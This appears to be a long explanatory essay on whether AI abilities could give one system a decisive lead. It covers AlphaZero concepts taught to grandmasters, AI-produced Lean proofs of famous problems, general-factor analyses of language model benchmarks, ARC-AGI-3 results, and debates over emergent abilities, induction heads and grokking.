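Someone who worked out a chess program's next move by hand, multiplying and adding the numbers in its neural network, would end up with an excellent move and no idea why it was good. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with the example of a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing any Chinese. One reply to Searle is that the person, the rulebook and the paper together understand Chinese. Even then, the person would be only a component of the thing that understands, so this reply doesn't help Deutsch.

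The work would also take far too long. A person doing one operation a second would need about 32,000 years to do a trillion operations, which a modern graphics chip does in well under a second.

However, following a thought usually takes much less work than having it. Someone who looks for the factors of 8,633 by trying each prime number in turn will succeed on the 24th attempt, with 89. Anyone they tell can check the answer with one multiplication, 89 × 97. A machine might likewise search through a trillion possibilities and then explain its answer on one page.

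In the formal systems that mathematicians use, some short statements have only enormously long proofs. No formula that a computer could evaluate sets a limit on how long the shortest proof of a provable statement can be, given the statement's length. If there were such a limit, a program could decide whether any statement has a proof by checking every proof up to that length, and Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no program can do this. Most of these proofs would be too long for any machine to follow, but some could be short enough for a machine and too long for a person.

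Deutsch's side can answer that new concepts make proofs shorter. A proof that fills a library when written using only addition may take a page once someone has defined multiplication and powers. Logicians have also shown that adding new axioms can shorten some proofs enormously. But neither point guarantees that every useful proof has a short version. Whether people could follow a superintelligence depends partly on what proportion of its best ideas can be compressed enough for a human mind to handle, and nobody knows that proportion.

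### Minds that are closed to some ideas

The philosopher Colin McGinn holds the opposing view. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he says that a mind is "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp that property. A monkey's mind can't grasp what an electron is, for example, and he sees no reason to think that ours can grasp everything.

McGinn's main example is the link between the brain and consciousness. We find experiences only by looking inward and neurons only by examining brains. He argues that neither source can give us the concept that would connect them. On his view, the link is perfectly natural, and a different kind of mind might find it simple.

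Deutsch answers that people get concepts by making guesses and testing them, not from their senses. Nobody saw curved space-time, for example, before physicists thought of it. McGinn, who had anticipated something like this answer, thinks we form theoretical concepts by analogy with what we observe, as when we imagine molecules as very small objects. His account fits molecules well, but it's harder to apply to quantum mechanics, which physicists use successfully although it resembles nothing they have seen.

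The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with monkeys. A monkey isn't baffled by electrons, because it can't understand the question, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness. This is a good reason to doubt that McGinn's example is closed to us. But it doesn't rule out closure in general, because we wouldn't notice questions that we couldn't understand.

If McGinn is right, a machine could have an idea that no amount of teaching would get across to us, which would be a qualitative gain in the strict sense. Deutsch's view rules this out. Even if some ideas were completely closed to humans, that wouldn't make the machine unrivalled, since a second machine built in the same way could have the same ideas.

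### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess allows a small test. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became far stronger than any human by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in the program that human players don't have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

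To choose a move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations, and for each position its neural network produces thousands of internal numbers. Schut and colleagues took the continuation that the program preferred and compared it with worse ones it had considered. They looked for a set of weights *v*, most of them zero, such that

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the internal numbers along the preferred and the worse continuation. They call such a set of weights a concept. Loosely speaking, it stands for something that AlphaZero's plan increases. When the plan avoids something instead, the inequality is reversed. To find advanced ideas, they searched positions where two versions of AlphaZero with slightly different strengths disagreed about the best move.

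This gave them many candidates, including familiar ideas and ones that applied to only one position. They filtered these in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version in less than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, to see whether it learned more than it did from random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
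- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each remaining concept from patterns in the network's response to grandmasters' games, and then from patterns in its response to AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1%.

Of every thousand candidates, about 17 or 18 would survive both filters.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

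| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did no better on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, normally considered a bad trade, and gains a lasting advantage. The plan works only because AlphaZero first provokes a pawn move that weakens the opposing king. The grandmaster missed the idea and called a move from another puzzle on the same concept "not natural".

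As Schut and colleagues acknowledge, four players are too few for firm conclusions, and seeing the solutions may just have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped to show whether the players had learned the specific ideas or only to look for such moves. The filters also made success more likely, because they kept only ideas that a weaker player had already learned from examples. So the study is modest evidence that the best human players can learn some of a superhuman program's ideas, but it can't show that they can learn all of them.

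Nobody defined the concepts for the grandmasters, and Schut and colleagues struggled to explain what two puzzles for the same concept had in common. People may therefore learn to use a machine's idea before anyone can explain it.

After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the earlier version of AlphaZero solved a concept's puzzles as well as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of training by self-play. If this holds outside chess, a rival that can observe a leading AI's decisions could learn some of its ideas with far less training than it took to discover them.

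### Proofs that nobody has read

In mathematics, people can check a machine's idea without understanding it by writing the argument in Lean, a programming language whose software verifies that every step follows logically. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems began to produce Lean proofs for famous problems.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced the first on 8 September, with a written proof and a Lean version. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI claims that it can when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once and found the solution in 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17 hours.

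Two weeks later, Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reported that mathematicians weren't learning much from the solution. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version doesn't faithfully translate the written proof. It often puts stronger conditions on the functions involved, so passing Lean's checks doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. It is as if a paper claimed something about all whole numbers while the code proved it only for even ones. The final theorem might still hold if the rest of the code used only even numbers, but nobody would have checked the paper's claim.

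Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument in late October.

By then they had much more to read. In early October OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, and warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 significant results in the release. If specialists could digest a hundred a year, they would need about seven years to get through them. Later that month OpenAI claimed a result in Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to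 do with it.

The most extreme case came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the hypothesis implies prime numbers stray as little as possible from a standard estimate of how many there are. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years. Alpöge chose the approach, but Claude supplied key steps, and he says he doesn't yet fully understand the result.

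Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on the code within a day, and all the steps were valid. Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had bugs at once, but the statement at the top of the file might also differ from the real Riemann Hypothesis. Someone has to confirm that the two match, and a few days after the announcement, nobody outside the team had reported doing so, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was nevertheless 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct.

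A colour-blind person can become equally certain of something they can't see. Suppose they hold a red ball and a green ball that look identical to them, and a friend says the colours differ. The colour-blind person puts the balls behind their back, swaps them or not, then shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. A friend who was guessing would be right twenty times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After twenty correct answers, the colour-blind person knows that the balls differ, but still can't tell which is which. Maynard is in a similar position. "We really wanted to know why it was true," he said.

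Mathematicians disagree about what such a proof is worth. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago, who thinks that understanding is the goal of mathematics, defended Alpöge and wrote that "the work on RH can begin".

These cases don't show that the proofs are beyond human understanding. The Riemann proof was only days old when these comments appeared, and Alpöge himself expects most of it to prove unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a rival 900-page draft proof without AI. If it is correct, humans can prove the theorem themselves, although that wouldn't mean they can follow Claude's argument.

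Humans also write proofs that others can't follow. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki published more than 500 pages that he said proved the abc conjecture, a major open question about whole numbers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact* (2023), nearly all mathematicians found the work impossible to make sense of. Two mathematicians later argued that it had a serious gap, and Mochizuki disagreed. Because there was no Lean version, mathematicians had to understand the argument to settle the matter.

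Lean also makes it easier for competitors to benefit from a discovery. Once a correct proof of the right statement is public, any person or AI can use the theorem, even if nobody understands the proof. A developer that wanted to keep its lead would have to keep the result secret.

### The abstraction barrier

Lerchner raises the opposite worry, that an "abstraction barrier" would keep AIs from forming really new concepts. He argues that computation only manipulates symbols, and that only an agent with experiences can turn the physical world into symbols. Today's models inherit concepts such as force and causality from human writing. If Lerchner is right, AIs might surpass us only in speed and memory, and humans could follow all their ideas, given enough time.

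Genewein and colleagues suggest that the rapid rise in AI test scores may reflect mastery of what humans already know. If so, the rise gives little reason to expect AIs to move beyond human reasoning at the same speed. But they treat it as an open question whether the limits of human knowledge are a barrier for AI, and they mention two ways around it. Large groups of AIs might go far beyond human level even if each member stays near it, and systems that learn by acting in the world might form their own concepts from what they observe.

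AlphaZero is evidence that a program can form concepts without learning them from people. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that many of its internal patterns correspond closely to human chess concepts, although it had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues then found patterns that seem to be missing from human games. This counts against the idea that AIs can only recombine human concepts. But AlphaZero's programmers gave it the pieces, the rules and the definition of a win, so it never had to turn raw observations into symbols.

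The Riemann proof might provide another test. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said people value such problems partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or an unexpected connection between existing areas. If specialists find either in the parts of the proof that Claude supplied, it will be hard to argue that AIs trained on human writing can't produce new abstractions. That still wouldn't refute Lerchner's claim about the physical world, because mathematics is already made of symbols.

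One weakness of Lerchner's claim is that it makes experience necessary for forming new concepts. A robot with cameras can predict what will happen, compare the prediction with what it sees and revise its categories when they fail. Lerchner would have to show why this isn't enough without experience.

Even such a robot would have to wait for the results of its experiments. Genewein and colleagues point out that new concepts about nature need testing against reality, and that chemical reactions, for example, take time. In fields that depend on experiments, an AI might therefore gain new concepts only as fast as the experiments produce results, however fast it thinks. A rival with a slower AI and better laboratories could then overtake it.

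## Do the abilities of AI systems rise together?

A rival with better laboratories can overtake a faster thinker because thinking fast and running experiments are separate strengths. As the example of fifty abilities showed, one system is much more likely to lead on everything if abilities are correlated. Psychologists have spent more than a century measuring how strongly abilities are correlated in people, and researchers have recently done the same for language models.

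### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, including tests that look unrelated. A correlation measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. Across a wide range of mental tests given to people, the average correlation is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023).

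Because the scores go together, one number can summarise much of the difference between people. Psychologists call it the general factor, or *g*, and it typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in scores. A simple way to calculate such a number is to find the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation, which statisticians call the first principal component. If there are *K* tests and every pair has the same positive correlation *r*, its share of the variation is

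(1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*

With 12 tests and a correlation of 0.45, this comes to about 50%. If the tests were unrelated, it would still be 8% with 12 tests and 25% with four, so a high percentage is weaker evidence that the tests are related when there are few of them.

The general factor describes the scores but doesn't explain them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews several rival explanations. Spearman believed in a single cause, a sort of "mental energy", and others have suggested faster or more efficient brains.

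Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that no such cause is necessary. If the mind has a thousand independent processes and each test draws on a random 500 of them, any two tests will share about 250, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. That is close to the average correlation between tests in humans, although such a mind has no general ability. Another explanation, mutualism, is that abilities help each other to develop. A child who reads well learns more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier.

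These explanations have different implications for AI. If a single cause lies behind all abilities, an AI with more of it should be better at everything. If the correlations arise because different abilities use some of the same mental processes, an AI could be superhuman at some of those processes and lack others. If they arise because abilities help each other develop during childhood, they might not appear in a system that learns each skill separately.

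A factor also describes differences within one population. Tall people tend to have long arms, but we can't infer from this how long a giraffe's front legs are. Researchers have found general factors in orangutans, dogs and deer, but these factors don't put dogs and deer on the same scale.

### The same pattern in language models

To look for a general factor in AI, researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of tasks) as a test. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, did this for 29 models, and Ilić and Gignac did it for 591. Krakauer and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) have since reported the same kind of analysis for other sets of models.

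| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82%, divided among three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by one factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by one component |

The three single-factor results are all higher than the usual figure for people, though the percentages are only roughly comparable because the methods differ. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found the same pattern in Danish, with one component accounting for 75% of the variation across eight sets of tasks.

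Burnell and colleagues' three factors are reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, which is skill at predicting the next piece of text. Models that were better at one tended to be better at the others, but the correlations were only 0.22 to 0.51. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, so improving one ability may weaken another. Burnell and colleagues say their statistical model fitted the data rather poorly, as they expected with only 29 language models. Many of those were different sizes or versions of the same few products.

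A more recent analysis found that the general factor explains less of the variation. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, analysed benchmarks created since 2023. The first component captured about half the variation. The second, which was only borderline significant, was higher for models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" after a colleague recognised this as a description of Anthropic's Claude models.

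### A shared ability or a shared budget?

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on very different tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one.

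Suppose a company has one team for mathematics and another for coding, and each team raises the models' score on its own benchmark by ten points a year. The two scores will be perfectly correlated across the company's models, even if neither team's work helps the other. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children of different ages because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

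Krakauer tried to correct for this by subtracting the steady improvement over time from each benchmark. The first component's share then fell from 90% to 77%, so time explains some of the pattern but not most. This doesn't rule out the contingent world, because a rich company can afford more of every kind of training than a poor one at the same date.

Model size has a similar effect. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, larger models tended to score higher on the general factor, with a correlation of 0.54. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a curve fitted to model size explains 25% of the variation in that factor. A bigger network may simply have room for more separate skills. Models also learn from overlapping collections of text, and a model that has absorbed more of it will know more about both medicine and law.

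The choice of tests also affects how strongly scores correlate. Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests included one on European history and one on American history, and scores on the two correlated at 0.97. None tested spatial ability, which is a standard part of human intelligence tests. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this probably strengthened the general factor they found, but point out that even the purely verbal parts of a human IQ test correlate less with one another (0.55 to 0.60) than their tests did (0.73 on average).

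Epoch AI compared how its benchmarks rank models and found a typical correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The difference is small, which favours a general factor. But Epoch AI warns that benchmarks will tend to correlate when the models tested have a wide range of release dates, since nearly any test ranks a 2025 model above a 2019 one.

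Krakauer thinks the general factor is now breaking up. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% for those released after September 2024, when companies began to sell models that reason at length before answering. The 64% figure comes from just four models, so it is weak evidence of a decline.

He also subtracts the general component from the scores on five benchmarks and finds that the remainders correlate negatively, at −0.24 on average. He takes this as a sign of underlying specialisation, but the subtraction itself would produce a similar figure. The five benchmarks count about equally towards the general component, so each model's remainders must add up to roughly zero, which forces the average correlation to be about −0.25. The correlations between individual pairs are more informative. After the subtraction, competition mathematics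 and advanced science still correlate positively (0.59), while school mathematics and advanced science correlate negatively (−0.80).

"Claudiness" is some evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic invested heavily in coding but its models did not become equally exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers this evidence weak. It thinks companies could keep improving on every benchmark in either world if they can pay for the data and computing power. A broad lead would be expensive in the contingent world, but still possible.

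### One number for each model

Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which has to compare models tested on different benchmarks. The paper's data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

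They assume that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows an S-shaped curve:

score(*m*, *b*) = *σ*(*α*_b × (*C*_m − *D*_b)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

*C*_m is the model's capability, *D*_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α*_b is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. If *α*_b is 1, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73% when its capability is one unit above it, and 88% when its capability is two units above it.

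A computer then looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the known scores. Two models with no test in common can still be compared through other models that took both sets of tests. Unlike some earlier measures, such as one by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), the method doesn't assume a link between performance and the computing power used in training. The published index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, a model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a score.

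The index is built on the assumption that a general factor exists, so it can't prove that one does, but how well it fits the scores is still informative. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the single number explained 71% of the variation in scores on average. The errors were systematic, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

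Ho and colleagues say that one number can't capture everything a model can do. They point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the index, even though the questions would be the same. The index therefore depends on how the benchmarks are weighted, like any other average. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite excelling in its field, and it publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

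*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares the index to IQ and argues that the size of its intervals depends on the assumed curve. A different curve might fit the scores equally well but make two 10-point gains at different levels unequal. The ranking of models would change much less, so the index is better evidence of which model is ahead than of how far ahead it is.

### Strong correlations with a weak spot

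A general factor among AI models says very little about how they compare with people. Here are some invented scores.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 80 | 2 |
| Model 3 | 90 | 3 |
| Typical person | 50 | 100 |

The models' scores on the two tests are perfectly correlated. Each model beats the one before it on both tests, and one factor accounts for all the variation among them. But a person scores far higher than every model on test B. Correlations don't depend on how high the scores are, so taking 50 points off every model's score on one test wouldn't change the general factor.

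Language models can therefore have only one to three underlying capabilities and still be jagged, meaning far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, as long as they are all weak at the same tasks. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that they can't. It is more convincing when it argues that analyses of this kind have disagreed about the number of factors because they used different models and too narrow a range of benchmarks.

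The table also shows why no single scale can rank people and models together. Model 3 does better than the typical person on test A but worse on test B, so any index that ranks one above the other will be wrong about one of the tests.

José Hernández-Orallo, a co-author of Burnell and colleagues' paper, has proposed measures that apply to one system at a time, without comparing it to a population. He separates capability, the difficulty of the tasks a system can do, from generality, how consistently it succeeds on tasks up to that difficulty. Suppose there are ten levels of difficulty with ten tasks at each. One system solves every task on the first five levels and none above them, while another solves half the tasks on every level. Both solve 50 tasks, but the first is much more general because it fails only on hard tasks, while the second solves some of the hardest tasks and fails at some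 of the easiest.

This describes jaggedness well, but someone has to decide what counts as difficult. If difficulty means how often people fail, a system whose strengths and weaknesses differ greatly from people's will seem to lack generality. Ranking tasks by how often AIs fail would instead make people look jagged.

Another approach is to compare a system with people on each ability separately. Dan Hendrycks and others proposed a definition of AGI in 2025 that does this. Krakauer explains that it requires an AI to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. The definition draws on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities such as reasoning, short-term memory and processing speed. Breadth matters as well as the average, because a system with full marks on nine out of ten abilities and zero on the tenth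 would average 90%, but an adult would still easily beat it at the tenth.

### From 0.5% to 62.7%

The best-known recent example of a weak spot is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games. The player has to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). People can solve every environment. The Decoder reported that all frontier models scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. The best scored 0.50%.

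That changed within six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported on 3 September that Astra had scored 62.7%. This is the like-for-like figure because it comes from the Standard harness, software that connects a model to the test and lets it carry forward only the notes it selects.

Astra did much better with another harness, the Provider Adapter. This harness preserves the model's reasoning as it plays and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra's score rose to 99.9%. Astra also needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

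OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no model on the leaderboard had passed the first level. With the two settings on, Sol solved all six levels.

The choice of harness therefore accounts for part of the measured gap between AI and people. A person who forgot every earlier thought and had to rely on a few notes would also play badly. The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing models, while the 99.9% score shows that a model with suitable software can match people at these games. The difference between the two suggests that Astra isn't yet good at deciding for itself what it will need to remember.

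ARC Prize says that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is an AGI. The games are closed worlds where the same move always has the same effect, and much of real life is less predictable.

### Does closing the gaps add up to general superiority?

An AI can dominate people on a list of tasks even if its developers had to train it for each task separately, but how it was trained does matter for tasks that aren't on the list.

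Suppose people are still better than a certain AI at 10% of all kinds of task. If we picked thirty kinds at random, the chance of missing all of these would be only about 4% (0.9³⁰). So an AI that beat people on thirty randomly chosen tests would probably be better than them at more than 90% of tasks. But if its developers had trained it for those thirty tests, its success would be almost no evidence of how well it would do at other tasks.

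Benchmark selection may also have the opposite effect, making AI look more jagged on famous benchmarks than it would on a random selection of tasks. Designers look for tasks that models do badly on. ARC-AGI-3, for example, followed two earlier ARC benchmarks that models had largely mastered. Epoch AI suspects that the tests with the most embarrassing results get the most attention.

A fairer test of generality is how well a model does on an unfamiliar kind of task before anyone has had time to train for it. The models of March 2026 did very badly on this test when they tried ARC-AGI-3, though they were already better than most people at many academic subjects. Astra's score in September is harder to interpret, because developers had known about this kind of game for months. Its score on the next such benchmark, on the day the benchmark is released, would be better evidence.

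Correlation between abilities gives more support to the idea that one AI could dominate another. Suppose a general factor accounts for 75% of the variation on each of 12 tests, and the rest of the variation is independent across tests. The table shows how often a model that is ahead on the general factor will also be ahead on the tests. It gives the lead in standard deviations, each equal to 15 points on an IQ scale.

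| Lead on the general factor | Ahead on any one test | Ahead on all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 89% | 25% |
| 2 | 99% | 92% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

A strong general factor makes a model very likely to dominate a much weaker one, such as a version from several years earlier, but hardly raises its chance of dominating a close rival. When Ho and colleagues compared models in late 2025, the top ten were within about 0.2 units of one another in capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, that is the difference between scoring 50% and 55%, and a rival that had specialised in the subject could easily close that gap.

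## Do new AI abilities arrive in jumps?

The leading AI models are similar in ability, but one could pull far ahead if important new abilities appear suddenly. In 2022, new abilities seemed to appear this way. In 2023, other researchers argued that many of the jumps came from how people scored the tests, and the debate has continued since.

### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its average prediction error, or loss, falls smoothly as developers make it larger and train it for longer. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) pointed out that scores on some tasks instead stay close to random guessing until models reach a certain size, and then rise steeply. They called an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do.

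Three-digit addition is a well-known example of an apparent jump. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) report that a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Part of that steepness comes from which sizes were tested. The second model is about twice the size of the first, but the third is 13 times the size of the second, and a model between those two might have scored somewhere in between.

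Wei and colleagues also describe a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the model's basic design was at fault. Google's PaLM, which had much the same design but 540 billion parameters, later beat chance. So a larger version of a system may succeed at a task that the smaller one fails completely.

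### Thirty steps in a row

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps appear because researchers choose all-or-nothing scores. If a model must get all 30 steps of a task right, and mistakes are independent, its chance of success is the product of its chances of getting each step right.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of mistakes | Whole task right |
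|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | about 1 in a billion |
| 80% | 6 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3 | 4% |
| 95% | 1.5 | 21% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | 97% |

A model that improves from 50% to 80% accuracy on each step has learned a lot, but its score on the whole task is still practically zero. Improving from 90% to 99% on each step then raises the whole-task score from about 4% to about 74%. Anyone who saw only the whole-task scores would think the ability had appeared suddenly.

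Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many symbols in each answer were wrong, and the curves became much smoother. They also found, using tests with more questions, that small models did better than chance. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

Wei and colleagues had already mentioned this possibility. On six of their tasks, they found the loss was improving even in small models whose scores were close to chance. But they thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because some of the jumps were on multiple-choice questions, where a model gives only one answer.

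### What the scoring objection leaves open

For many purposes, a task has to be done entirely right to be useful. A proof with one invalid step doesn't establish its conclusion, and a program with one wrong line may not run. A company whose AI's success rate on such tasks rises from 4% to 74% can do things it couldn't before, even if the underlying improvement was gradual.

Partial credit can also mislead. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000.

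Some jumps remain when the scoring is continuous. According to Berti and colleagues, Du and others trained models of three sizes and tested them throughout training. On several benchmarks, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below a threshold and then rose, whatever the model's size. On two of these benchmarks, the researchers also measured the probability the models gave to the right answer and still found the jump.

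Two more recent studies that Berti and colleagues describe seem to contradict each other. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transitions. Zhao and others (2026) trained at least 200 small networks at each size, changing only the random starting point. Near the critical size, the networks fell into two groups, those that had learned the task and those that hadn't. The share that succeeded rose smoothly with network size.

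An example shows how both could be right. Suppose successful networks score 90% and failed ones 10%. If 30% of networks succeed at one size and 60% at the next, the average rises from 34% to 58%, which looks gradual, although hardly any network scores close to the average. A developer who trains one very expensive model sees only one of these results. Two companies with similar methods and budgets could therefore get very different scores by luck, and the one whose model failed might only need to train another.

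Many of the jumps may also come largely from one improvement, which is that larger models are better at learning from examples in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Lu and others in which models attempted 22 tasks without any worked examples in the prompt and did little better than chance on all but two.

### Abrupt changes inside networks

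Researchers have found that a mechanism behind some in-context learning, the **induction head**, forms quite suddenly. If a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" appears again later, this part of the network finds the earlier "Mrs" and makes the word that followed it, "Dursley", a more likely prediction. This takes two layers. The first attaches to each word a record of the word before it, and the second finds a word whose record matches the current word.

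*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) found that induction heads form during a short period of training in which in-context learning also improves sharply. The period didn't coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and the same thing happened with different training texts. Afterwards, the models were worse at predicting a word when the preceding word had earlier been followed by a different one, which is the mistake an induction head would make.

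*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a more controlled experiment. A small network had to choose one of five labels for an item, using two labelled examples in its input. It first learned to choose randomly between the two labels in the examples, which is right half the time. Then its accuracy suddenly rose to 99.99%, just as induction heads formed.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) showed that in a simplified network, the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the wait. An abrupt change can therefore be predictable, at least in a very simple system.

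**Grokking** is a delayed kind of learning. A network practises a task such as arithmetic on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. It soon memorises all the sums it is training on but does badly on new ones. After a long period with no visible progress, it starts getting the new ones right too.

Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analysed such a network and found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. They add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. Once they knew the method, they could measure how much of it was present earlier in training, and they found that it had grown gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the score on new sums changed sharply when the method was complete and the network then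 lost its memorised answers.

Grokking shows that an abrupt rise in a score, a gradual process and a change of method can occur together. The change of method is also qualitative for sums outside the training set, because memorised answers don't help with them however long the network runs. But the network changed its method just by training for longer, and a rival could do the same. Developers may therefore need only to spend more to achieve a qualitative gain in what a system can do.

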